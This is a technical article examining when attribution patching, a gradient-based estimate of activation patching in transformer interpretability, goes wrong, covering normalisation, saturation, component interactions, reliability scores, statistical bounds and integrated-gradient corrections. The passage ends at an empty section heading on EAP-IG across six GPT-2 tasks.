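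The same formulas give the error for a patch to the whole residual stream just before the final normalisation, because the logit difference is a linear function of the normalised stream. Suppose M is −3 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one, the two streams have equal length and cosine similarity c, and the learned offset is zero. The exact effect of inserting the clean stream is 6. The gradient estimate is 3 + 3c, which is 5.7 if c is 0.9 and only 3 if the streams are at right angles. Nanda expected attribution patching to work almost perfectly near the final layer, because so little of the model comes after it, and was surprised that it did not.

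This problem should be much smaller for small components. Two unrelated vectors in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the change in one head's output is usually nearly at right angles to the rest of the stream, and the gradient loses almost none of it. Kramár and colleagues therefore expect freezing to help with whole residual streams but not with heads and neurons, though they did not test this on a real model.

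Freezing also assumes that the model does not use the length to compute anything. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample. Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer affect all the logits about equally, which on its own does not change the probabilities. These "confidence neurons" make the model more or less certain by changing the length of the stream. Replacing the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages changed the model's loss, but had no effect in a version of the model without LayerNorm. An estimate with a frozen length would give such neurons scores close to zero.

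Freezing the length can also cause a large error for ordinary heads. Baroni and colleagues computed each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct token in GPT-2 small, once with the length frozen and once exactly. Across 1,000 passages, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average exact effect. The discrepancy would probably be smaller for a logit difference, because rescaling the stream changes any quantity in proportion to its size, and one logit can be much larger than the difference between two.

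### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If normalisation were the main reason that attribution patching fails on the residual stream, removing it should make the estimates more accurate. Baroni and colleagues tested this by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm step with a fixed average, which makes the step linear. Changing every step at once ruins the model, so they changed one at a time and trained the model briefly after each change. The resulting versions of GPT-2 predict text almost as well as the originals. For GPT-2 XL, the loss rose by about 0.03.

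They then compared attribution patching with exact patching on 480 IOI prompts, using the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small. As a control, they gave another copy of the model the same amount of extra training but kept its LayerNorm. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions. The errors were no smaller without LayerNorm, and on average they were 0.026 larger, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

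This is fairly strong evidence that most of the error in these patches comes from parts of the model other than LayerNorm, such as attention or the MLPs. LayerNorm may contribute little because the clean and corrupted streams in IOI point in similar directions, so that 1 − cos θ is small. But the model without LayerNorm has different weights and makes more confident predictions, and its other nonlinear parts may have become harder to approximate. The experiment also covers only one task and one model size. It does not show how much the frozen variant would help the original GPT-2.

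### Patch size and stable regions

Nanda compared estimated and exact effects for many kinds of component on IOI in GPT-2 small. The estimates were poor for the residual stream and the output of the first MLP layer. They were good for the outputs of all the other layers, head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights. Even for the residual stream, the estimates roughly located the important information.

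A linear estimate gets worse as the patch gets larger. For the earlier curve, M(a + t) = M(a) + 0.4t − 0.075t², the estimate overstates the effect by 4% at t = 0.2, by 23% at t = 1 and by 60% at t = 2. The leading error term grows with the square of the patch size, while the estimate grows only in proportion to it. Because normalisation divides by the length of the whole residual stream vector, the patch's size matters relative to the rest of the stream. Patching the full residual stream is the largest possible patch at one position.

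The first MLP layer is a special case because its output makes up a large part of the residual stream at that depth, and in GPT-2 small it seems to work as an extension of the token embedding, the vector that initially represents each token. There are only about 50,000 tokens, and the model never has to process a point halfway between "John" and "Mary", so training doesn't require it to respond smoothly along the line between them.

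There is direct evidence that the response is often not smooth. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token of two prompts, giving vectors A and B. They replaced A with A + α(B − A), increasing α from 0 to 1 in 50 steps, and measured how far the output had moved from its original value at each step.

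The output of a small Qwen2 model changed at a nearly constant rate when the last words of the two prompts were close in meaning, as in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". When the last words called for different continuations, as in "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output barely changed at first, then changed sharply and levelled off. The logit difference between the two predicted next words followed a similar curve. The researchers call the flat stretches stable regions.

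Attribution patching would underestimate the effect on such a pair whichever endpoint of the patch it takes the gradient at, as it does for a head that moves its attention from one saturated state to another. Recomputing a single softmax exactly would not fix the estimate here, because the flat regions are in the response of the whole network.

The problem may get worse with scale. Janiak and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts to compare OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In models with random weights, the curves were almost straight. They saw similar patterns in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. They made most of their patches after the first layer, and the curve was smoother when they patched after layer 7. They did not measure attribution patching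 itself, so the size of the resulting error is unknown.

### Choosing the components

Linear estimates are better for small components, which is also where researchers most need them. Exact patching of large components often takes little compute. In GPT-2 small, for example, patching the residual stream at every layer and position of a 15-token prompt takes 180 forward passes. Kramár and colleagues recommend gradients for heads and neurons and lean towards exact patching for whole layers or groups of layers. If a long prompt makes that too slow, they suggest patching components in groups.

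Splitting a component into smaller ones makes the individual estimates more accurate, but not their total. Because the method is linear, the estimate for an attention layer's output equals the sum of the estimates for its heads. Suppose two heads in one layer each raise t by 1 on the curve above. Each has an exact effect of 0.325 and an estimate of 0.4, a tolerable error. Patching both has an exact effect of 0.5, but the estimates sum to 0.8. For heads in different layers, the sum does not even equal the linear estimate for patching them together, because the change in a later head's output already includes part of the earlier head's influence.

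The accuracy of the estimate also depends on where the component ends. In the earlier GELU example, a patch from −3 to 1 made the estimate from the neuron's input far too small. The reverse patch, from 1 to −3, makes it too large. The slope at 1 is 1.083, which gives a predicted change of −4.33 in the output, but the true change is −0.845. Scoring the neuron after GELU avoids both errors because GELU is no longer linearised, although everything later in the network still is.

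### When two components depend on each other

Even perfect estimates of single patches can miss the effect of patching several components together. Suppose that M = xy, where x and y are the activations of two components, and that both are 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. Starting from the corrupted prompt, changing only x or only y to 1 leaves M at 0, so exact patching gives each component a zero. Attribution patching does too, because the slope with respect to x is y and the slope with respect to y is x, and both are 0. But patching both components raises M from 0 to 1.

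The result is zero because each patch changes only one component, not because of the linear approximation. With y fixed, xy is linear in x, so attribution patching's estimate for a single patch is exact.

The function M = xy behaves like a logical AND, because it is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The corresponding function for OR is x + y − xy, which is 1 if either input is 1. Real networks can also build these functions from saturating curves, such as the sigmoid σ. For example, σ(12(x + y) − 18) is close to an AND, and σ(12(x + y) − 6) is close to an OR. The table gives approximate effects for both kinds.

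| Circuit and patch direction | Exact effect of one patch | Estimate, product form | Estimate, sigmoid form | Exact effect of both patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, clean into corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND, corrupted into clean | −1 | −1 | −0.03 | −1 |
| OR, clean into corrupted | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |
| OR, corrupted into clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

When clean activations are patched into an AND, or corrupted ones into an OR, patching either component alone has no effect, even when measured exactly. A better gradient cannot help, but reversing the patch direction or patching both components can. When clean activations are patched into an OR, or corrupted ones into an AND, exact patching finds both components, and the linear estimate misses them only if the function saturates. Verification and the corrections for saturation are useful in these cases. A researcher cannot distinguish these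 situations from a near-zero estimate alone.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imagined AND circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Inserting corrupted activations at the head, the neuron or either word embedding breaks the behaviour, so patching in this direction finds the whole circuit. Inserting clean activations one at a time restores the behaviour only at the neuron, because its activation already combines the two words. Redundant heads, such as the backup name movers in IOI, act more like an OR.

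*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to circuit discovery and adds an ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately. It proves that inserting corrupted activations can recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, while inserting clean ones can recover complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. Most discovery methods insert corrupted activations, so their circuits can leave out redundant parts. A faithfulness test will not detect this omission, because one working input to each OR gate is enough to preserve the behaviour.

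### How large the interactions are

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. They use four runs:

interaction = M(clean) − M(corrupted, with the clean component) − M(clean, with the corrupted component) + M(corrupted)

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND circuit and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR circuit. It also equals the fall in M when the researcher corrupts the component in the clean run, minus the rise in M when the researcher restores it in the corrupted run. The interaction is zero if the later network is linear between the four runs, or if nothing outside the component changes between the prompts. Otherwise, its maximum size depends on how far the component moves, how far everything that bypasses it moves, and how curved the later network is.

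This explains why closely matched prompts help. Nanda describes a name mover head's attention as an AND between a query that encodes which name is repeated and keys that encode where each name is. If the two prompts differ only in which name is repeated, patching the query alone is enough. If all the names differ, patching the query alone leaves the head with the wrong keys.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by exact effect in each patch direction. The rank correlation between the two directions was 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task in which the prompts differ by one singular or plural word. On IOI it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but only 0.509 when it used three different names, so that no name was repeated. In GPT-2 medium, that last correlation fell to 0.15. Because these are exact effects, none of the disagreement comes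 from gradients. An estimate that closely matches exact patching in one direction can therefore rank components very differently from exact patching in the other.

Neither patching direction ranks every head correctly. Inserting corrupted activations understates the importance of the backup name movers, whose interactions are negative, as in an OR gate. Inserting clean activations gives near-zero scores to the heads that detect the repeated name, because their contribution depends on other heads being active. Running both directions at least shows which components have large interactions.

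Researchers sometimes test circuit-discovery methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from written code, because the correct circuit is then known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such models, so a method that ignores interactions can do well on these models and still do badly on a trained one.

The patched components also interact with one another. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference on IOI by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered it by about 4.7. If every head outside the circuit has a score of zero or more, no sum of separate scores can predict both results, because adding heads could not reduce the predicted drop.

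A linear estimate for a group of components is always the sum of the estimates for its members. Zhang and Wang note that patching components jointly adds a cross term for each pair, which their component-by-component correction leaves out. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads. Kramár and colleagues' statistical test for missed components bounds only the effects of single components, so it could miss two redundant heads even if the model needs at least one of them.

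When a researcher knows one member of an interacting pair, Nanda suggests patching it first and then taking a new gradient. In the xy example, setting x to 1 in the corrupted run raises the slope with respect to y from 0 to 1, so the estimate for y becomes 1, which is correct. This takes one more forward and backward pass for each set of known components. It does not help find the first member, and the simplest way to do that is to reverse the patch direction.

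*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a search algorithm, JuntaLearner, that does not need a known starting point. It scores whole sets of components and gradually learns which sets to try, so it does not have to test every combination. Earlier methods that allowed for interactions had to assume part of the answer, such as a main circuit whose backups they then looked for.

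## Detecting and measuring the error

A few extra model runs can usually show which kind of error affects an estimate. The table starts from the signs a researcher is likely to notice first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is near zero, but the patch changes the activation a lot | Saturation, or direct and indirect effects that cancel | Patch the component exactly. If the effect is large, measure M at several points along the patch. A flat stretch at the start points to saturation |
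| The estimate and the exact effect have opposite signs | M changes direction along the patch, or a small error has tipped two effects that nearly cancel | Measure M along the patch, and compute the direct effect separately |
| The score changes with the linearisation point | M curves along the patch, or the component interacts with the rest of the prompt | Compare exact effects in both patch directions. If they are the same size, the cause is curvature |
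| The estimates for the parts do not add up to the exact effect of the whole | Each part has its own error, or the parts interact | Patch each part alone, then all of them together |
| The estimate is large and the exact effect is small | M levels off along the patch, or backup heads compensate | Measure M along the patch, and patch the suspected backups together with the component |

The fourth test can split an error into its sources. The two heads in the earlier example had estimates of 0.4 each, exact effects of 0.325 each, and a joint effect of 0.5. The estimates sum to 0.8, which is 0.3 more than the joint effect. The exact single effects sum to 0.65, so half of the excess comes from errors in the individual estimates and half from the interaction between the heads.

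### Estimates against exact effects

A researcher who has exact effects for a set of components can plot each component with its estimate on the horizontal axis and its exact effect on the vertical axis. Accurate estimates lie on the diagonal. False negatives lie near the vertical axis, false positives near the horizontal axis, and sign errors in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants. If all the points lay on a line through the origin with slope 2, every estimate would be half the exact effect, but the components would still be ranked correctly.

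Estimates with a smaller error in effect size can still rank heads less accurately. Zhang and Wang took the five attention heads with the largest exact effects and divided their average error by the range of exact effects. This error was 15–22% on IOI across five models and 42–69% on factual completion. Some of the difference may be because the corrupted prompt for factual completion contained a random token instead of a swapped name. Gemma-2-2B's factual estimates had an error of 52% but ordered about 86% of all pairs of heads correctly. Pythia-410M's IOI estimates had an error of only 22% but ordered about 68% of pairs correctly. Researchers should therefore check the ranking if they need only a shortlist, and the effect sizes if they plan to publish them.

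### The curve along the patch

The scatter plot shows which estimates are wrong. To find out why, the researcher can apply the patch gradually, setting the activation to a + λδ and recording M for values of λ from 0 (no patch) to 1 (the full patch). Attribution patching follows the tangent to the curve of M against λ from λ = 0 to λ = 1, and E is the gap between the curve and the tangent at λ = 1. After an exact patch, the researcher already knows both ends of the curve, so measuring nine points in between takes nine more forward passes.

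A curve that stays flat and then moves sharply indicates saturation or one of the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found. If the curve rises and then falls below its starting point, the estimate has the wrong sign. If the curve is concave (bends downwards throughout), E is negative, so the estimate overstates positive effects and understates negative ones, such as the fall in attention weight from 0.998 to 0.5 in the sigmoid example.

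Comparing the slopes at the two ends takes less computation than tracing the curve, but it can miss curvature between them. For the head whose relative score moves from 6 to −6, both slopes are 0.0025, which would suggest a straight line. A single run at the midpoint shows that the weight there is 0.5, whereas the tangent predicts 0.98.

### The docstring edges

Syed and colleagues made both kinds of plot in 2023 for the task of completing Python documentation (docstrings). They chose this task because its model, which has four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, is small enough to patch every edge exactly. The estimates correlated weakly with the exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the line fitted to them had a slope of 0.531.

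The meaning of that slope depends on the axes. The attribution scores are evidently on the horizontal axis, because Syed and colleagues' caption describes an edge with a badly overstated effect as the rightmost point. The line therefore predicts exact effects from estimates. However, Syed and colleagues write that they plot the attribution scores against the activation patching scores, which would normally put the estimates on the vertical axis. The slope would then suggest that the estimates are about half the size of the exact effects.

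From this slope, they conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. That does not follow when the correlation is this weak. For an ordinary least-squares line,

slope = correlation × (spread of exact effects / spread of estimates)

The correlation is √0.27, or about 0.52, so the ratio of the spreads is 0.531 / 0.52, or about 1.02. The estimates and the exact effects are almost equally spread out, and the slope is low because the two agree poorly. With the axes swapped, the slope would be 0.27 / 0.531, or about 0.51, and the same reasoning would lead to the opposite conclusion, that the estimates are half the true size. The plot is good evidence of large errors on individual edges, but not of a twofold overstatement that halving every score would correct.

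The curves along the patch give firmer evidence about the most extreme edges. In the first case Syed and colleagues examine, corrupting the edge slightly raises the logit difference. The curve is concave, so the tangent at the clean end overestimates the increase. They show two more concave curves in an appendix, both for edges that start at the model's embeddings. Their explanation is that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model, and they say that curves for edges between other components do not bend this way. This is similar to the explanation for the poor estimates of GPT-2's first MLP layer. Because the docstring model has no MLPs, the curvature here must come from attention or normalisation.

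### The second-order term

Attribution patching drops everything after the first-order term of the Taylor expansion, so its error is

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

where the remainder, Φ(δ), collects the higher-order terms. Because δᵀHδ is the second derivative of M with respect to λ at the start of the patch, the second-order term is the error that would result if the curvature stayed at its starting value throughout. The remainder accounts for changes in the curvature along the way. In the earlier example M(a + t) = M(a) + 0.4t − 0.075t², the curvature is constant. For a patch of size 2, the second-order term is therefore −0.3, which is the whole error.

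If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance, the remainder is at most L|δ|³/6. Zhang and Wang estimated L by measuring the curvature at the start, middle and end of each patch. The remainder stayed within the resulting bound for 82% of the component–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The exceptions do not contradict the theorem, because three points can miss the place where the curvature changes fastest, which makes the estimate of L too low. A bound computed this way is therefore only a rough guide.

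### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang use the second-order term to predict which estimates are bad before any exact patching. Their reliability score divides the size of this term by the size of the estimate:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |Δ̂|

A high value means the estimate is unreliable, despite the measure's name. In the quadratic example, the value is 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. This equals the error as a fraction of the estimate because there is no remainder.

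For the sigmoid, the slope at weight w is w(1 − w), and the second derivative is w(1 − w)(1 − 2w). Dividing the second derivative by the slope leaves 1 − 2w, so the reliability score is ½|δ| · |1 − 2w|. For the patch from 6 to 0, this is ½ × 6 × 0.995, or about 3. The next table gives the score for all four patches from the saturation example.

| Patch to the relative score | Estimated change in weight | True change in weight | Reliability score | Actual error / estimate |
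|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | −0.015 | −0.498 | 3.0 | 33 |
| 0 to 6 | +1.5 | +0.498 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 6 to −6 | −0.030 | −0.995 | 6.0 | 33 |
| −0.85 to 0.85 | +0.36 | +0.40 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The score marks the two saturated patches as unreliable, but it greatly understates how wrong their estimates are. In the tail of the sigmoid, the slope and the curvature shrink together, so their ratio stays moderate however flat the curve becomes. Adding the second-order term to the first estimate gives −0.059, which is still about eight times too small.

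The score does not detect the error in the second row. The sigmoid is steepest at 0, where its second derivative is zero, so the score is 0 even though the estimate is three times too large. Any patch that starts where the curve switches from bending one way to the other has this problem. Because the estimate here is too large, the component ranks high, and exact patching of the top estimates will correct it.

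Computing the score requires the product Hδ. The researcher can compute it without building the full Hessian by taking the gradient of M, multiplying it by δ and differentiating the result. According to Zhang and Wang, this takes about three times the computation of a single backward pass. They also describe processing all components in the same two backward passes, but if every component moves at once, the result for each one includes cross terms with all the others. For M = xy, with x and y both moving from 0 to 1, neither component has any curvature of its own, but the shared calculation assigns each a value of 1. To isolate each component's own curvature, the researcher must either run a separate calculation for each component or, as in the later paper by Zhang and colleagues, average over random combinations of signs so that the cross terms cancel apart from noise.

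### How well the score finds bad estimates

Zhang and Wang tested the reliability score on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. They counted an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. The AUC was 0.70, which means a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with bad estimates. Of the flagged estimates, 36% were bad. These percentages imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, and about 3% of the unflagged ones. A low score is therefore fairly reassuring. Because most of the flagged estimates were not bad, a high score is only a reason to check the estimate.

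The same figures suggest that researchers should use the score as a yes-or-no flag. At this threshold, it flags 89% of bad estimates and about 31% of good ones. If it ordered components at random within the flagged and unflagged groups, the AUC would be 0.79. The reported AUC is lower, so it must order components worse than chance within at least one group.

The threshold may not transfer between experiments either. In a separate analysis of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that the same threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of components. The mix of components or prompts may explain the difference.

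The score did much better once the smallest patches were separated out. When components were divided into quarters by the size of δ, the AUC was above 0.97 in each of the three upper quarters, for every model tested. Dividing them by exact effect gave the same result. Leaving out the quarter with the smallest exact effects is reasonable, because a tiny exact effect can produce a huge relative error that doesn't matter in practice. But a researcher can filter only by δ in advance, because the exact effects are what they are trying to find.

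The reliability score is most useful for head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, the duplicate-name head whose effect the linear estimate understates by a factor of 4.4. It scores 1.32, well above the 0.3 threshold, so a researcher who checked flagged components would have found it even though it ranked 27th.

### Local and downstream curvature

The evidence that Zhang and Wang give for blaming the downstream network, not the function next to the patched component, comes from neurons' inputs. Let z be a neuron's input, f its activation function and y = f(z) its output. The chain rule separates the two sources of curvature:

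d²M/dz² = M′(y) · f″(z) + M″(y) · f′(z)²

The first term is the local curvature, scaled by the effect of the neuron's output on M. The second is the curvature of everything downstream. Zhang and Wang compare the left-hand side with f″(z) alone, which leaves out M′(y). That factor differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so f″(z) would correlate poorly with the total curvature even if the downstream network were linear. The near-zero correlation they report is therefore weak evidence for their claim.

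Omitting M′(y) also undermines their test of a local correction. They used ½ f″(z)δ² and found an error above 750%, far worse than with no correction. If f″(z) is 0.5, δ is 2 and M′(y) is 0.02, the correct local term is ½ × 0.02 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.02. Without M′(y), it is 1, which is 50 times too large.

A fairer test is to compare estimates made from the inputs and outputs of the same kind of neuron. Only the activation function lies between the two, so any error that disappears at the output is local to that function. The reported median error for Pythia-410M is 35.2% for inputs and 4.3% for outputs. For Pythia-2.8B, it falls from 35.4% to 6.2%. The Pythia-410M samples differ in size, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The activation function therefore causes most of the error in estimates for neurons' inputs.

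The claim is true almost by definition for head outputs and the residual stream, because they feed into the rest of the network without a nonlinear function of their own. The main source of error therefore depends on where the component ends.

Zhang and Wang also inaccurately describe AtP* as a purely local correction that relies on local curvature. The softmax repair by Kramár and colleagues recomputes the attention weights exactly, so it does not approximate curvature. GradDrop removes the gradient through whole layers downstream, so it is not local. In an appendix, Zhang and Wang test a version of AtP* that they wrote from the published description. They say that it linearises the softmax and suppresses gradients for components whose activation changes region, which matches neither repair. They also list it as requiring the same computation as ordinary attribution patching, although GradDrop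 needs an extra backward pass for every layer. The modest results of their version, such as a fall in the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, are therefore weak evidence about AtP* itself.

### Bounding what the estimates missed

Interpolation curves and reliability scores apply to one component at a time. Kramár and colleagues offer a test for how large an effect one of the remaining components could still have after a researcher has verified the top K.

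The test patches random subsets. On each run, every component enters the subset with a small probability p (1% or 3% in their experiments), and the researcher patches the whole subset at once and records the change in M. After many runs, each component has two averages, one over the subsets that include it and one over those that do not. The difference between them estimates the component's own effect:

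estimated effect = average with the component − average without it

Each run contributes to the estimates for all components, so the number of runs does not have to grow in proportion to the number of components. If there are several prompt pairs, each run can use a different one.

The researcher then chooses a threshold θ and tests the hypothesis that a component's effect is at least θ in size. This reverses the usual statistical test, which starts by assuming no effect. Here the aim is to rule out a large one. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to differ in size and variance, uses

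t = (θ − |estimated effect|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of runs with and without the component, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of the changes in M. The test is one-sided, because only a large positive t counts against the hypothesis.

For example, suppose 10,000 runs use p = 1%, so about 100 subsets include a given component. M changes by 0.52 on average when the subset includes the component and 0.50 when it doesn't, and both standard deviations are 0.2. The estimated effect is 0.02 and the denominator of t is about 0.020. At 99% confidence t must reach about 2.36, so the test rules out any effect above 0.02 + 2.36 × 0.020, or about 0.07. Four times as many runs would halve the margin.

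The researcher repeats the calculation for every unverified component and reports the largest bound. The researcher need not correct for the number of components, because if one of them has an effect of θ or more, the procedure fails only if the test wrongly clears that component, which happens at most 1% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues applied the test to Pythia-12B after setting aside the top 1,024 components. On one pair of prompts, the test found the largest missed effect reasonably early. On a set of prompts with no large misses, the bound kept tightening as they added runs, and the test took much less computation than verifying the 1,024 components on every pair.

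The bound assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of patching a subset is approximately the sum of its members' separate effects. Kramár and colleagues prove that if components interact only in pairs, the estimate for each one is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. A small p reduces this bias, but many small interactions can still add up. With 100,000 components and p = 1%, each run patches about 1,000 at once, so additivity is a strong assumption. The attention heads in GPT-2 small clearly violate it on the IOI task, since corrupting all 144 lowers the logit difference by less than corrupting only the 26 in the IOI circuit.

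Redundancy is the most serious case. If patching either of two heads alone has no effect but patching both changes M by 1, then with p = 1% the expected estimate for each head is only 0.01, and the test will probably miss both. The bound also applies to the average signed effect over the prompts, so a component with strong effects in opposite directions on different prompts can be missed. The t-test assumes that the measured changes are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues inspected the changes and found this was usually true, but they suggest a bootstrap, which resamples the measured runs, as a more reliable alternative that takes more computation.

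### A sampling plan

A researcher with a limited number of exact patches must divide them between finding important components and measuring the error of the other estimates. Patching the components with the largest estimates serves only the first purpose. Zhang and colleagues tested this in three models by using the median error of those components to adjust all the unchecked estimates. The adjustment made the results worse in eight of nine settings. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, it nearly doubled the average error.

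They had more success when they sorted components into eight equal groups by the size of the estimate and drew the same number at random from each. Samples of 32 or 64 components corrected the other estimates better than samples of 16, and 128 gave no consistent further gain. On Gemma, a simple random sample worked about as well.

One layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 MLP neurons, and Zhang and colleagues allowed 256 exact patches per layer. For the purpose of checking estimates, a researcher could divide them as follows:

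1. Patch the 160 neurons with the largest estimates. This removes false positives and corrects signs.
2. Patch 32 neurons that look suspicious for another reason, such as a high reliability score, or a near-zero estimate despite a large change in activation.
3. Sort the remaining 14,144 neurons into eight groups by the size of the estimate, and patch eight chosen at random from each group, for a total of 64.

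The researcher should summarise the errors of the three groups separately, because the first two are deliberately unrepresentative. Each neuron in the random sample represents 221 others, so the sample's errors are typical of the unchecked estimates.

A sample of 64 cannot rule out rare failures. If none of the 64 has a large error, the share of large errors among the unchecked neurons could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence, or about 650 neurons. If only four of the 14,144 neurons have large errors, the sample has less than a 2% chance of including any of them. Reducing the upper limit from 4.6% to 0.1% would take about 3,000 random patches. The subset test is a better use of computation for detecting rare failures, as long as additivity is plausible.

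Finding a large effect in the random sample is a much stronger result than finding none. If one of the 64 neurons has an exact effect as large as those near the top of the ranking, there are probably many more like it among the unchecked neurons. The researcher should then trace that neuron's curve along the patch to find the cause of the error, and repeat the ranking with a method that corrects for that cause.

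## Corrections from extra gradients and exact patches

Attribution patching uses the slope at the start of the patch as if it applied all the way to the end. A researcher can improve the estimate by taking gradients at more points or by adding a term for the curvature. They can also patch a few components exactly and use the errors in those components' estimates to adjust the estimates for the rest.

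### Averaging gradients along the patch

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the start with the average slope over the whole patch. With λ running from 0 (no patch) to 1 (the full patch), the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + λδ) · δ dλ

The formula is exact for any smooth M. In practice, the researcher takes the gradient at S points, averages the results and multiplies by δ.

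In the earlier sigmoid example, the patch lowers a position's relative score from 6 to 0, and its attention weight falls by 0.4975. If we divide the patch into five equal segments, their midpoints are 5.4, 4.2, 3.0, 1.8 and 0.6. The slopes there rise from 0.0045 to 0.2288 and average 0.08294. Multiplying that average by the score change of −6 gives an estimate of −0.4977. Ordinary attribution patching gives −0.015, and adding only the second-order term gives −0.059. Five midpoints also give a close estimate for the patch from 6 to −6, where the curve is flat at both ends. The estimate is −1.005, and the true change is −0.995.

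These gradients describe one component's path, with everything else left unpatched, so each component needs its own S forward and backward passes. An exact patch takes one forward pass and has no error. Zhang and Wang estimate that a ten-point version for every head in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task, which they call infeasible. But patching the same 1,024 heads exactly takes about a thirtieth of the computation, and they had to do that anyway to measure the error.

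Interpolation only saves computation if many components share each run. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies it to sparse features, which are directions in activation space that a separately trained network extracts, and moves their activations between zero and their actual values in ten steps. Hanna and colleagues point out that only components the model computes in parallel, such as the heads of one layer, can be interpolated in the same run without distorting each other's scores. The number of runs therefore grows with the number of layers, but not with the number of features.

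### Blending the prompts

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), the method that Hanna and colleagues introduced, avoids this cost by interpolating the input embeddings. It runs the model on m blends of the clean and corrupted prompts and averages the gradients at the receiving end of each edge:

score(u→v) = δᵤ · (1/m) Σₖ ∇M(input to v, on blend k)

They use m = 5, so five forward and backward passes cover every edge in the model.

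Increasing m does not make this score converge to the exact effect of patching the edge, because all the other components change at the same time. In the earlier AND example, M = xy, and both x and y go from 0 to 1 as the prompt changes. If both rise evenly, the slope with respect to x is y, which averages ½ over the blends, so each component scores ½. Exact patching gives each component an effect of 0 or −1, depending on the patch direction. Each component also scores ½ under the OR function.

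This can help in circuit discovery, because EAP-IG detects both members of these AND and OR pairs, while exact single patches in one direction can miss them. But the score is a component's share of a joint change, so a researcher should not report it as an estimate of Δ. The formula also multiplies the average gradient by the total change in u's output, although the output may not change evenly. If a head switches its attention abruptly halfway between the prompts, the average still includes gradients from blends where its output hardly changes.

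### Steps, sampling rules and artificial inputs

The original EAP-IG takes gradients at 1/m, 2/m and so on of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, so it includes the clean prompt but never the corrupted one. If the clean score in the sigmoid example is 6 and the corrupted score is 0, five points placed this way give −0.349, which is 30% too small in magnitude. Including the corrupted end instead of the clean one gives −0.646, which is 30% too large. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses midpoints for this reason. With the same number of gradients, the error shrinks as 1/m² for midpoints but only as 1/m for endpoints.

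The formula in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms* sums eleven gradients, from k = 0 to k = 10, but divides by ten. If the code follows the formula, its estimate is 10% too large even when the effect is perfectly linear.

Recommended step counts vary widely. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps and found little change in circuit faithfulness beyond 2 steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) measured the numerical error of integrated gradients on language models and settled on 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen. Selecting a circuit requires only that the important edges rank near the top, so a rough integral may be enough. Hanna and colleagues also suggest that their clean and corrupted prompts are closer together than an ordinary input and a blank baseline, which would make the path easier to integrate.

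A researcher can check the step count by summing the integrated gradients of all the input embeddings, which should equal the difference in M between the two prompts. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that any gap equals the numerical error of the integral. The researcher already knows M on both prompts, so the check takes no extra runs. It can miss errors in individual scores that cancel in the sum, and it does not cover components deeper in the model.

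No text can produce an input halfway between "John" and "Mary". When a researcher interpolates between blended prompts like this, the model's behaviour at those inputs becomes part of the score. When a researcher interpolates a single component instead, strange behaviour along the way affects only the number of points needed, because the integral depends on M at the two ends. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a change in probability among a model's layers, addresses a related problem, in which gradients are large at steps where the output does not change. Its estimator attributes nothing to those steps, and the contributions from all steps add up to the full change however few steps there are.

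### EAP-IG on six GPT-2 tasks

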